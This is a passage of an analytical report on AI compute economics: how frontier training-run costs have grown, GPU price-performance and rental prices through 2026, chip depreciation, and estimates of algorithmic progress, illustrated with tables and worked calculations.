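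The choice of method makes little difference to the growth rate. Estimating costs from cloud rental prices gives growth by a factor of 2.5 a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs has a larger effect, raising the factor to 3.0, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7.

Epoch AI's current figures show faster growth, with training compute rising by a factor of 5 a year and training cost by a factor of 3.5. The compute estimate has a 90% interval of 4 to 6. If chips improve at the current rate, that interval would mean cost grows by a factor of 2.7 to 4.0 a year.

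The older 2.4 falls just below that range. The two rates cover different periods and different sets of models, and the older one includes Google's cheaply priced runs. Individual models give a rate in between. These are some of the costs that Epoch AI lists, in 2023 dollars:

| Model | Developer | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Cost of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2M |
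| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40M |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30M |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50M |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500M |

The cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of 2.9 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.0 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. By the end of that second period, a dollar bought about 1.9 times as much training compute, but the amount of compute used rose 24-fold, so the cost still rose 12.5-fold.

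### Why the known record has stopped rising

Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's data, that the cost of the most expensive training run on record rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. If it had grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, it would have risen about 65-fold by then, to $2.6 billion.

Missing data could explain most of this gap. Epoch AI's list of costs contains no run after Grok 4, so any more expensive run since then would be missing from the record. If the record had kept tripling each year after July 2025, it would have reached $1.5 billion by July 2026, or 37 times the cost of GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, that one missing year would account for about two-thirds of the gap.

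OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Outsiders therefore lack the figures they would normally use to calculate how much compute those models took to train.

Researchers can sometimes estimate a model's compute from its test scores instead. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch did not use the method on reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering, because their scores may follow a different pattern. Its mid-2025 list therefore has no compute figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most leading models released since then are also reasoning models, so the gap in the data has probably widened.

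But part of the slowdown was real. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, about as much as GPT-4 had two years earlier. The fivefold growth in compute describes the models that used the most compute, which for a while were often not the best ones.

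### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The slowdown is clearest in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, required a very large training run. Epoch AI estimates that it used 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days, at $1.50–3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of roughly $390 million, but the cost could be anywhere from $130 million, if all three inputs were at the low end, to $1.2 billion, if all were at the high end.

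GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pre-training would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. That would have cost about $1 billion at Grok 4's cost per calculation, or $1.6 billion with H100s at 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

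Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training, the stage after pre-training in which a model learns to reason through problems, among other things. Most developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive, which let them cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million.

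OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments and more suitable training data, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at coding. So it scaled up post-training on a smaller model instead.

This is the best evidence that the cost of a frontier run can shrink, but the saving may not be repeatable because it depended on post-training being such a small part of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. After that, further increases would raise the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5, though it accepted that a shortage of good data or training tasks could slow growth.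 GPT-6 models are now out, but Epoch AI's list has no cost estimate for them.

OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's estimate, which is based on projections that The Information reported.

### The billion-dollar forecast

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The calculation starts from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and multiplies it by 2.4 each year for 3.8 years, which gives $1.1 billion.

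In August 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that models costing over $1 billion to train would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model", according to Fortune. Those dates were too early, at least for models with known costs. The most expensive of these in 2025, Grok 4, cost about $500 million.

The slower forecast has held up better. On its trend line, a record run in July 2025 would have cost about $300 million, but Grok 4 cost $500 million. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year from that level, the record would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026.

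Anthropic's spending is a check on whether that has happened. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In the first half of the year, at most 27% of such spending went to serving customers. If that share still holds, at least $7 billion a quarter goes to other uses, mostly research and development. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 10–23% of research and development compute at three other companies. At the same shares, Anthropic would spend $0.7–1.7 billion a quarter on final runs, or roughly $3–7 billion a year.

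Anthropic trains several models, and its final runs may take a smaller share of its budget than those of the other three. Even so, a budget of that size could easily include a billion-dollar run. The forecast has probably come true slightly early, although no run with a published cost confirms it.

Total spending on final runs also depends on the number of large runs. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. At Grok 4's cost per calculation, 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million, so 30 models would cost at least $3 billion in total. The 2030 runs should cost less per calculation, but there would be far more of them.

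### How long a run can last

A developer can train a larger model without buying more chips by running the same ones for longer. Training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. This cannot continue much longer, because at some point a developer would get a better model by waiting for better chips and methods and then training for less time.

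The break-even point follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a developer must finish by a certain date and cannot change its chips or methods once the run begins. Each month of delay costs a month of computing but makes the remaining months more productive. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of G a year, the best length is:

length in years = 1 ÷ ln G

Epoch AI assumes that gains from methods multiply by 3 a year and gains from hardware by 1.35, so G is 4.05 and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months (90% interval: 6.1 to 14.2 months). On current trends, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

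This limit could increase purchases of compute. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, larger and better clusters contribute the remaining factor of 3.6. If chips keep improving at the current rate of 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, the cost of buying such a cluster grows by a factor of 3.6 ÷ 1.49, or 2.4 a year. Once runs stop getting longer, developers can let the growth of compute slow to a factor of 3.6 a year, and the cost of a run will also grow by 2.4 a year. Or they can keep compute growing by a factor of 5 by spending 3.4 times as much on the cluster each year. They could also link several existing data centres for one run, which would postpone part of the purchase but take capacity away from other work.

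### The final run and the rest of the bill

Before a final run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic training data and trains models that it never releases. Final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, according to Denain and Wu. They found similar results for two Chinese companies that published their compute spending when they sold shares to the public:

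| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5bn | 9.6% | $480M |
| MiniMax | $141M | 22.6% | $32M |
| Z.ai | $216M | 12.3% | $27M |

Each row covers about a year of spending. The shares are uncertain, and one video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run costs. Without that model, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. But all three companies, though very different in size, spent most of their research compute on work other than the runs that produced their released models.

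These shares imply that total research compute costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. The estimate for GPT-4's development used a multiple of only about 2.2, but it covers work on one model, while a company's total also includes research for later models and failed projects. Experiments may also have become a larger part of the work since GPT-4. Either way, the price of a final run excludes most of the compute a developer must buy to make that run possible.

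The developer or its supplier must also pay for the whole cluster before the run begins. GPT-4's final run used up about 5% of the $800 million spent on its hardware. The rest bought capacity that had lost value before the run or remained available for other work.

Contracts are larger still because they cover several years and every use of compute. Grok 4's $490 million would pay for about three days of OpenAI's contract with Oracle, at the average rate of $60 billion a year. The largest known data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could supply Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours in about a week. Even a $3 billion run would be 1% of the Oracle contract. But if a company spent $3 billion a year on final runs, and those runs took the same share of its research compute as OpenAI's did in 2024, it would need about $31 billion of research compute a year. Over five years, that would come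 to more than half the value of the Oracle contract, and the company would need additional compute to serve customers.

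## How much more computing does a dollar buy each year?

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing each year since 2023, but rental prices have not fallen correspondingly. The price of renting an H100, by then a three-year-old chip, rose by about 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. The newest Nvidia chips cost more to rent in November 2026 than a year earlier, even after a sharp fall that month.

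### Price-performance of the chips sold

Epoch AI estimated how many chips of 24 types companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It then divided the combined performance of those chips by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Performance here is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the numbers it works on, so that chips using different number formats can be compared. Prices are in 2025 dollars.

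Average performance per dollar weights each chip by how much buyers spend on it, so the average can rise even when no chip gets much cheaper. For example, Nvidia's GB200 overtook the H100 (which Epoch groups with the similar H200) at the turn of 2025. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| | H100/H200 | GB200 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, late 2024 | $19.6bn | $7.7bn | $27.3bn |
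| Performance per dollar, late 2024 | 0.90 | 1.72 | 1.13 |
| Spending, early 2025 | $8.7bn | $19.8bn | $28.5bn |
| Performance per dollar, early 2025 | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.50 |

The combined figure for late 2024 is (0.90 × 19.6 + 1.72 × 7.7) ÷ 27.3 = 1.13. It rose by a third in one quarter, almost entirely because buyers switched to the GB200.

Performance per dollar therefore improves in spurts. Across all 24 chips, it grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, took over. By the end of 2025 the changeover was mostly complete, and the average rose by only 2–3% between the third and fourth quarters. The next jump probably won't come until a newer generation, such as Vera Rubin, sells in large numbers.

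The 49% is the slope of a trend line through the twelve quarters, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the computing a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a lower rate, about 40% a year.

### Comparison with older estimates

Earlier estimates were mostly between 30% and 40% a year. An estimate of the cost of GPT-4's training run used 38%, and Epoch AI's calculation of how long a run should last used 35%. Part of the difference between these figures and the new measure is probably due to method. An older Epoch AI series tracks leading chips by release date and includes each chip's share of the server cost, while the new measure tracks what companies bought and excludes the server cost.

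The old figure of 38% is inside the new interval, so the two estimates do not clearly conflict. A comparison over a longer period supports the higher rate. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it has roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore grew 37 times in about nine years, or 49% a year, though this comparison uses only two chips.

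The choice of growth rate matters over the life of a contract. After five years, a dollar would buy 5 times as much computing if the amount it buys grows 38% a year, and 7.3 times as much if it grows 49%.

### Limits of the measure

Epoch AI uses peak performance from specification sheets. Real work also depends on memory, networking and software, so chips may improve faster or slower at a particular task than their peak speed suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its peak computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Each unit of peak computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before, so the 49% is probably too low, at least for running agents.

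Epoch also simplifies prices by using one representative price for each chip and, except for the H100 and H200, keeping it the same in every quarter. The series ends in 2025, so it doesn't include the jump in memory prices in 2026.

Epoch prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, because neither sold its chips directly in the period covered. At that price, Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. A customer would get less, because Google adds its own margin when it rents the chips out. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 lowers the average for the last quarter of 2025 by only about 6%. The effect could grow, since the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

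### The price of a gigawatt

Newer chips usually cost more each, even when their computing is cheaper. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $37,000 for a GB200, compared with $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. The newer chip also draws more power, so fewer of them fit in a gigawatt:

| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | $26,000 | $37,000 |
| Chips per gigawatt | 690,000 | 480,000 |
| Cost of chips for one gigawatt | $18bn | $18bn |
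| Computing per gigawatt, in H100-equivalents | 690,000 | 1.2 million |

The chips for a gigawatt cost about the same in both cases, but the GB200s provide about 1.75 times as much computing. A company that orders by the gigawatt therefore gets more computing for about the same price, and its bill falls only if it orders fewer gigawatts. This helps explain why the Oracle and Volta contracts cost about the same per gigawatt-year.

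A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Chips are less than half of the up-front cost. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, and the rest includes the building, cooling, power equipment and electricity.

These figures also give a rough idea of what a supplier can earn. At Oracle's price of $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year, a supplier with typical costs would recover its initial spending in 3.1 years, before interest and tax. Over five years it would receive about $67 billion and spend $42.5 billion, leaving $24 billion for interest, tax and profit, and it would still own the building.

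Higher interest rates from nervous lenders could offset a large part of the savings from better chips. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18% in late November, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. If a supplier borrowed the whole $38 billion, each extra percentage point of interest would cost it $380 million a year, or about 3% of Oracle's price.

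### Memory, margins and short notice

Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor, makes up 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. At that share, a 10% rise in the price of this memory adds about 6% to the total cost of the components.

Ordinary memory became more expensive too. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some data centre operators delayed or abandoned projects as a result, which left less new capacity to rent.

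The buyer also pays the margins of every company in the supply chain. Nvidia's are relatively high, which is one reason its chips offer less performance per dollar than Google's do at cost. When supply is short, sellers can charge far more than the hardware normally costs. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, but resellers in China, where US rules ban direct shipments, ask about $3 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026).

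Small customers and those in a hurry also pay a premium. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX charged smaller customers $15–15.50 an hour for each Blackwell chip until late November, when it cut the price to $10–12, closer to Anthropic's and Google's bulk rates. Waiting is not always cheaper, though. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were so worried about future supply that they agreed to pay more than the current rate to reserve capacity.

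### Rents since 2023

Rents are usually quoted per GPU-hour, or chip-hour. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for one-year H100 contracts, with ranges that cover the middle half of the market.

| Period | One-year H100 rent per hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
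| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| July 2025 | $1.70–2.00 | $1.85 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| December 2025 | $1.45–2.00 | $1.73 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | $2.08 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

From early 2023 to October 2025, the midpoint fell by 44%, or about 21% a year. By April 2026 it had regained more than half of that loss. On-demand capacity, which customers can rent without a long contract, was sold out.

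The size of the 2026 increase depends on the chip and the contract. Rents on one-year H100 contracts rose by 39% from December to April. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the head of the price tracker Silicon Data said that on-demand rents for the A100, H100 and B200 at specialist cloud companies had risen by 15–20%. About 30% is a reasonable middle estimate. In India, rents rose by 20–70% over a year, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*, and some startups responded by signing three-year contracts or buying their own chips.

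B200 rental prices reached $6.11 an hour on 30 May and then slipped, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). But many list prices were still rising in the autumn. Amazon's rate for H100s reserved in advance rose from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October, according to IntuitionLabs. The cloud company Nebius announced its second price increase in three months, effective 1 October, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*.

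List prices are higher than what many customers pay. In mid-October, the median advertised H100 rent was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

The prices that AI companies charge customers for each unit of output fell sharply while hardware rents rose (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Cheaper AI output therefore does not show that the hardware behind it has become cheaper to rent.

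### The fall in November

Rents for Blackwell chips fell in November, as AI shares were also dropping. Estimates of the fall vary widely:

- An index of B300 rents fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026).
- On-demand B200 rents fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*.
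- Contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% during the month, by SemiAnalysis' estimate, which IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reported.
- The head of one AI company signed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average, according to NOWnews. An executive at another company said that some multi-year rents had fallen by 30–40%.

The largest figure comes from a single executive. The three market-wide measures all show a fall of 7–10%, which reverses only a small part of the earlier increase. Even after the fall, renting a B300 cost 58% more than a year earlier, when it cost $4.55 an hour.

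Much of the fall seems to have come from extra supply. In mid-November, the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, and Asian data centres that had counted on those customers began offering the capacity to American customers. The head of the firm behind the B300 index called this a temporary influx. Weaker demand may also have contributed. Some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

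Rents for large contracts may be following a different trend. Elon Musk said that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising significantly for large blocks with fast networks. SpaceX sells large blocks, so he benefits if buyers believe this, but he was also publicly looking for GB300s to rent at the time.

### Why rents for old chips rose

According to SemiAnalysis, H100 rents held firm and then rose, and some customers renewed their contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rents to drop as cheaper computing from Blackwell chips arrived.

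This suggests that new chips were scarce. Computing on a GB200 costs about 43% less to buy than on an H100. If anyone could get new chips quickly, owners of H100s would have to cut their rents until the old chips were equally good value, but that did not happen. If a B200 does about 2.5 times as much computing as an H100, as a GB200 does, its peak rent of $6.11 is about $2.40 for the computing of one H100, the same as one-year H100 contracts cost in April. The comparison is imperfect because the B200 price is for on-demand use, which normally costs more, but renters were clearly not getting the full 43% saving.

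Nieboer (2026), in *Hot Rocks and Moving Bottlenecks*, adds that chips were in shorter supply than power. If electricity had been the tighter limit, operators would have unplugged their old chips first, because old chips do less computing per watt.

During a shortage, rental prices depend more on what buyers will pay than on what hardware costs. Much of the gain from better chips then goes to their owners or makers, and buyers' costs don't fall until supply catches up.

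### How fast do chips lose value?

Companies that own chips spread the purchase price over the years they expect to use them. Many cloud companies use six years, and until the recent shortage financial analysts criticised this as too long. The researchers who priced GPT-4's training run instead tied a chip's loss of value to the improvement of newer chips. The table shows the share of the purchase price that would remain under each assumption:

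| Assumption | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps over six years | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| Newer chips improve by 38% a year | 72% | 38% | 20% |
| Newer chips improve by 49% a year | 67% | 30% | 14% |
| Equal steps over three years | 67% | 0% | 0% |

The first three assumptions give similar values after five years but differ most midway through that period. After three years, a gigawatt's worth of chips, bought for $18 billion, is worth $2–4 billion more under the six-year schedule than under the two assumptions based on newer chips. An owner using that schedule who had to sell or refinance then could find they had overstated the chips' value.

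The strongest evidence that chips have a long useful life is the H100's rent, which in April 2026 was still 79% of its level three years earlier. SemiAnalysis argues that higher rents lengthen a chip's useful life because owners can keep earning from it. The investor Tunguz (2026) disagrees. He takes the widening gap between B200 and H200 rents, from $0.28 an hour in November 2025 to $1.80 by April 2026, as a sign that older chips are losing value. But a wider gap shows only that the H200 is worth less relative to the B200, and the H100's rent rose over the same months.

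Those high rents may not last if the shortage ends. The investor Michael Burry warned in November that rents could drop further if the reports of steep falls were true. Anthropic reportedly will not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which will test how much a large block of chips that age is worth to new customers.

The return on buying the newest chips depends heavily on rents over the next few years. At $7.19 an hour for each chip, a B300 server in constant use would earn back its US purchase price in 1.5 to 2.4 years, not counting power, the building and interest. If rents fell by 40%, that would take 2.5 to 4 years. The owner would still earn back the price if the server lasted six years, but might not if it lasted three.

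The life of a chip also affects how much a buyer must spend to maintain its current computing. If chips keep improving by 49% a year and sellers pass on the gain, replacing a set of chips with the same amount of computing would cost 30% of the original price after three years and 9% after six. Whichever side is right about depreciation, a buyer that wanted no more computing would spend far less on its next set of chips.

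## How fast does the cost of a fixed level of capability fall?

A buyer who wants the same AI capability every year saves from better methods as well as cheaper computing. The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about 3 a year. Estimates range from 1.6 to 60, mostly because they measure different things. The price of using a model of a given ability fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in 2024 and 2025.

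### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. If last year's methods need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some test score and this year's need 10²⁴, progress was a factor of 3.

Researchers have three main ways to measure it:

1. Choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with the least compute so far, and see how quickly that minimum falls.
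2. Fit a statistical model to many AI models at once, and credit better methods with whatever improvement the growth in compute does not explain.
3. Train models with old and new methods side by side and compare the compute each one needs. This is the most direct test, but researchers can usually afford it only at a small scale.

The best-known estimate comes from a statistical model that Anson Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024 to data on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they found the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. The *International AI Safety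 Report 2026* (2026) gives about the same range.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho has since listed reasons to doubt his own number. With updated data, the interval widens to between 1.5 and 64. The model also wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and correcting for this could make estimated progress as much as nine times slower. If progress is instead measured by tracking the minimum compute, a single pair of models can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute. Repeated every month, that fivefold gain would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

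Other estimates of this kind are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a factor of 4 to 8, depending on which family of Meta's Llama models it used to calibrate the effect of compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated 60 by tracking the minimum compute at many capability levels and giving some levels more weight than others. Ho's best guess is now about 10, including progress in post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

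Some of the fastest apparent progress comes from distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the compute. Estimates that include distilled models therefore measure the cost of matching an existing capability rather than reaching it first. That is the relevant cost for a buyer satisfied with a fixed capability, as long as somebody else has paid for the larger model.

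### Gains that depend on scale

Much of the measured progress may be available only to developers who train large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models without the main innovations of the past decade to measure how much compute each one saved. Most cut compute by less than half. All the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), together cut compute by a factor of 7.9 in the smallest runs. With published estimates added for innovations they could not test, the combined factor was still below 100, while Ho and colleagues' rate implies a factor of 22,000 over the same eleven years.

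Most of the difference could come from the Transformer and the "Chinchilla" rule, which says how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. Both save more compute as training runs get larger. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the scale of notable models in 2023, the total gain rose to 3,360-fold, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

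| Size of training run (FLOP) | Estimated gain, 2012–2023 | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | About 20 | 1.3 |
| 10¹⁸ | 155 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3,360 | 2.1 |

The last row is the least certain. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the researchers had to extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude.

If the pattern is right, a small developer gains less than a large one from the same published methods. At the smallest scale in the table, better methods helped less than better chips did.

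The threefold rate also partly reflects larger training runs. Developers got more out of the Transformer each year because they kept making their runs bigger, and the usual estimates count this as progress over time. A buyer who repeats a run at the same level gets only the savings from new methods. In one illustration by Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever-larger modern models gains about 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but the same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so their yearly gain by that comparison is zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a simple model in which capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become.

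Two newer studies held the scale fixed and found slow progress. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported on models trained with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 in total. Better data alone reduced it by a factor of 12, and better model designs alone by a factor of 3.7. Most of the datasets were selected from the same scrape of the web, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve their selection. The study did not test synthetic data, which the leading developers use widely.

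The other study, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), uses a public contest to train a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) as quickly as possible. Gundlach found a gain of about 1.6 a year with the training data held constant, and about 2.2 with a rough allowance for better data.

### Repeating a $100 million run

Suppose that a training run costs $100 million today and a developer wants to produce an equally good model later. If chips deliver 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year, and methods improve by a factor of 3, then:

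cost after n years = $100m ÷ (1.49 × 3)ⁿ

The cost is $22 million after one year, $5.0 million after two and $1.1 million after three. The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Based on | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Retraining at small scale | $7.4M |
| 2.1 | Extrapolated experiments | $3.3M |
| 3 | Best-known estimate | $1.1M |
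| 10 | Ho's best guess | $30,000 |

A developer that rents its chips may not benefit from the hardware gain, because rental prices have not fallen along with hardware costs. Without that gain, the threefold rate gives a cost of $3.7 million. All of these figures represent a fall of more than 90%, so only the size of the fall is uncertain.

### What DeepSeek's models cost

The most famous cheap training run produced DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips and performed about the same or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

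GPT-4 is a better test of the formula, because more time had passed. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard approximation for training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute, 21 months after GPT-4's release, which implies a 2.9-fold gain per year. GPT-4's final run would have cost roughly $80 million at cloud rents, or 14 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. The formula predicts the same factor, though the match is this close partly by luck. DeepSeek-V3 is the better model, since it beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's improved version from 2024, on most of the tests that DeepSeek published, so the saving at equal quality was larger.

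DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this took two runs of 198 and 80 hours on 512 H800s, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost about $295,000, or about $5.9 million including V3's training run. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

The $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes staff and, as DeepSeek had written, earlier research and experiments. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* pointed out that much of the public took it to be the whole cost of developing the model. If the final run took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (10–23%), that compute would have cost about $25–58 million in total. Buying the 2,048 chips would have cost about $53 million at the 2025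 price of an H100, excluding servers and networking.

DeepSeek's cost figure may also omit the cost of the models it learned from. In September 2026, three US agencies alleged in an advisory that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to extract capabilities from American models and use them to train V3 and R1. PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026) quotes the advisory, which also names five other Chinese companies. If the allegation is correct, DeepSeek's low cost depended partly on what American companies had already spent. The cost of repeating a capability would then fall more slowly if leading developers stopped making new models or found a way to block copying.

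Other developers have published similar figures. The chip-hours below come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), and the costs assume $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Training | 2.1M (H100) | $4.2M |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Training | 1.4M (H100) | $2.8M |
| Apertus-70B | Training | 6M (H200) | $12M |
| MiniMax-M1 | Reinforcement learning only | 0.26M (H800) | $0.5M |

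Like DeepSeek's, these figures leave out some costs. *Olmo 3* (2025) focuses on how long the work took because a single dollar figure hides the experiments around the main run. Choosing one setting for one stage of post-training meant running four versions, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, which cost about $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Such experiments are a small expense for any one model, but a developer that wants to repeat a capability has to pay for them as well as for the final run.

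### Retraining GPT-2

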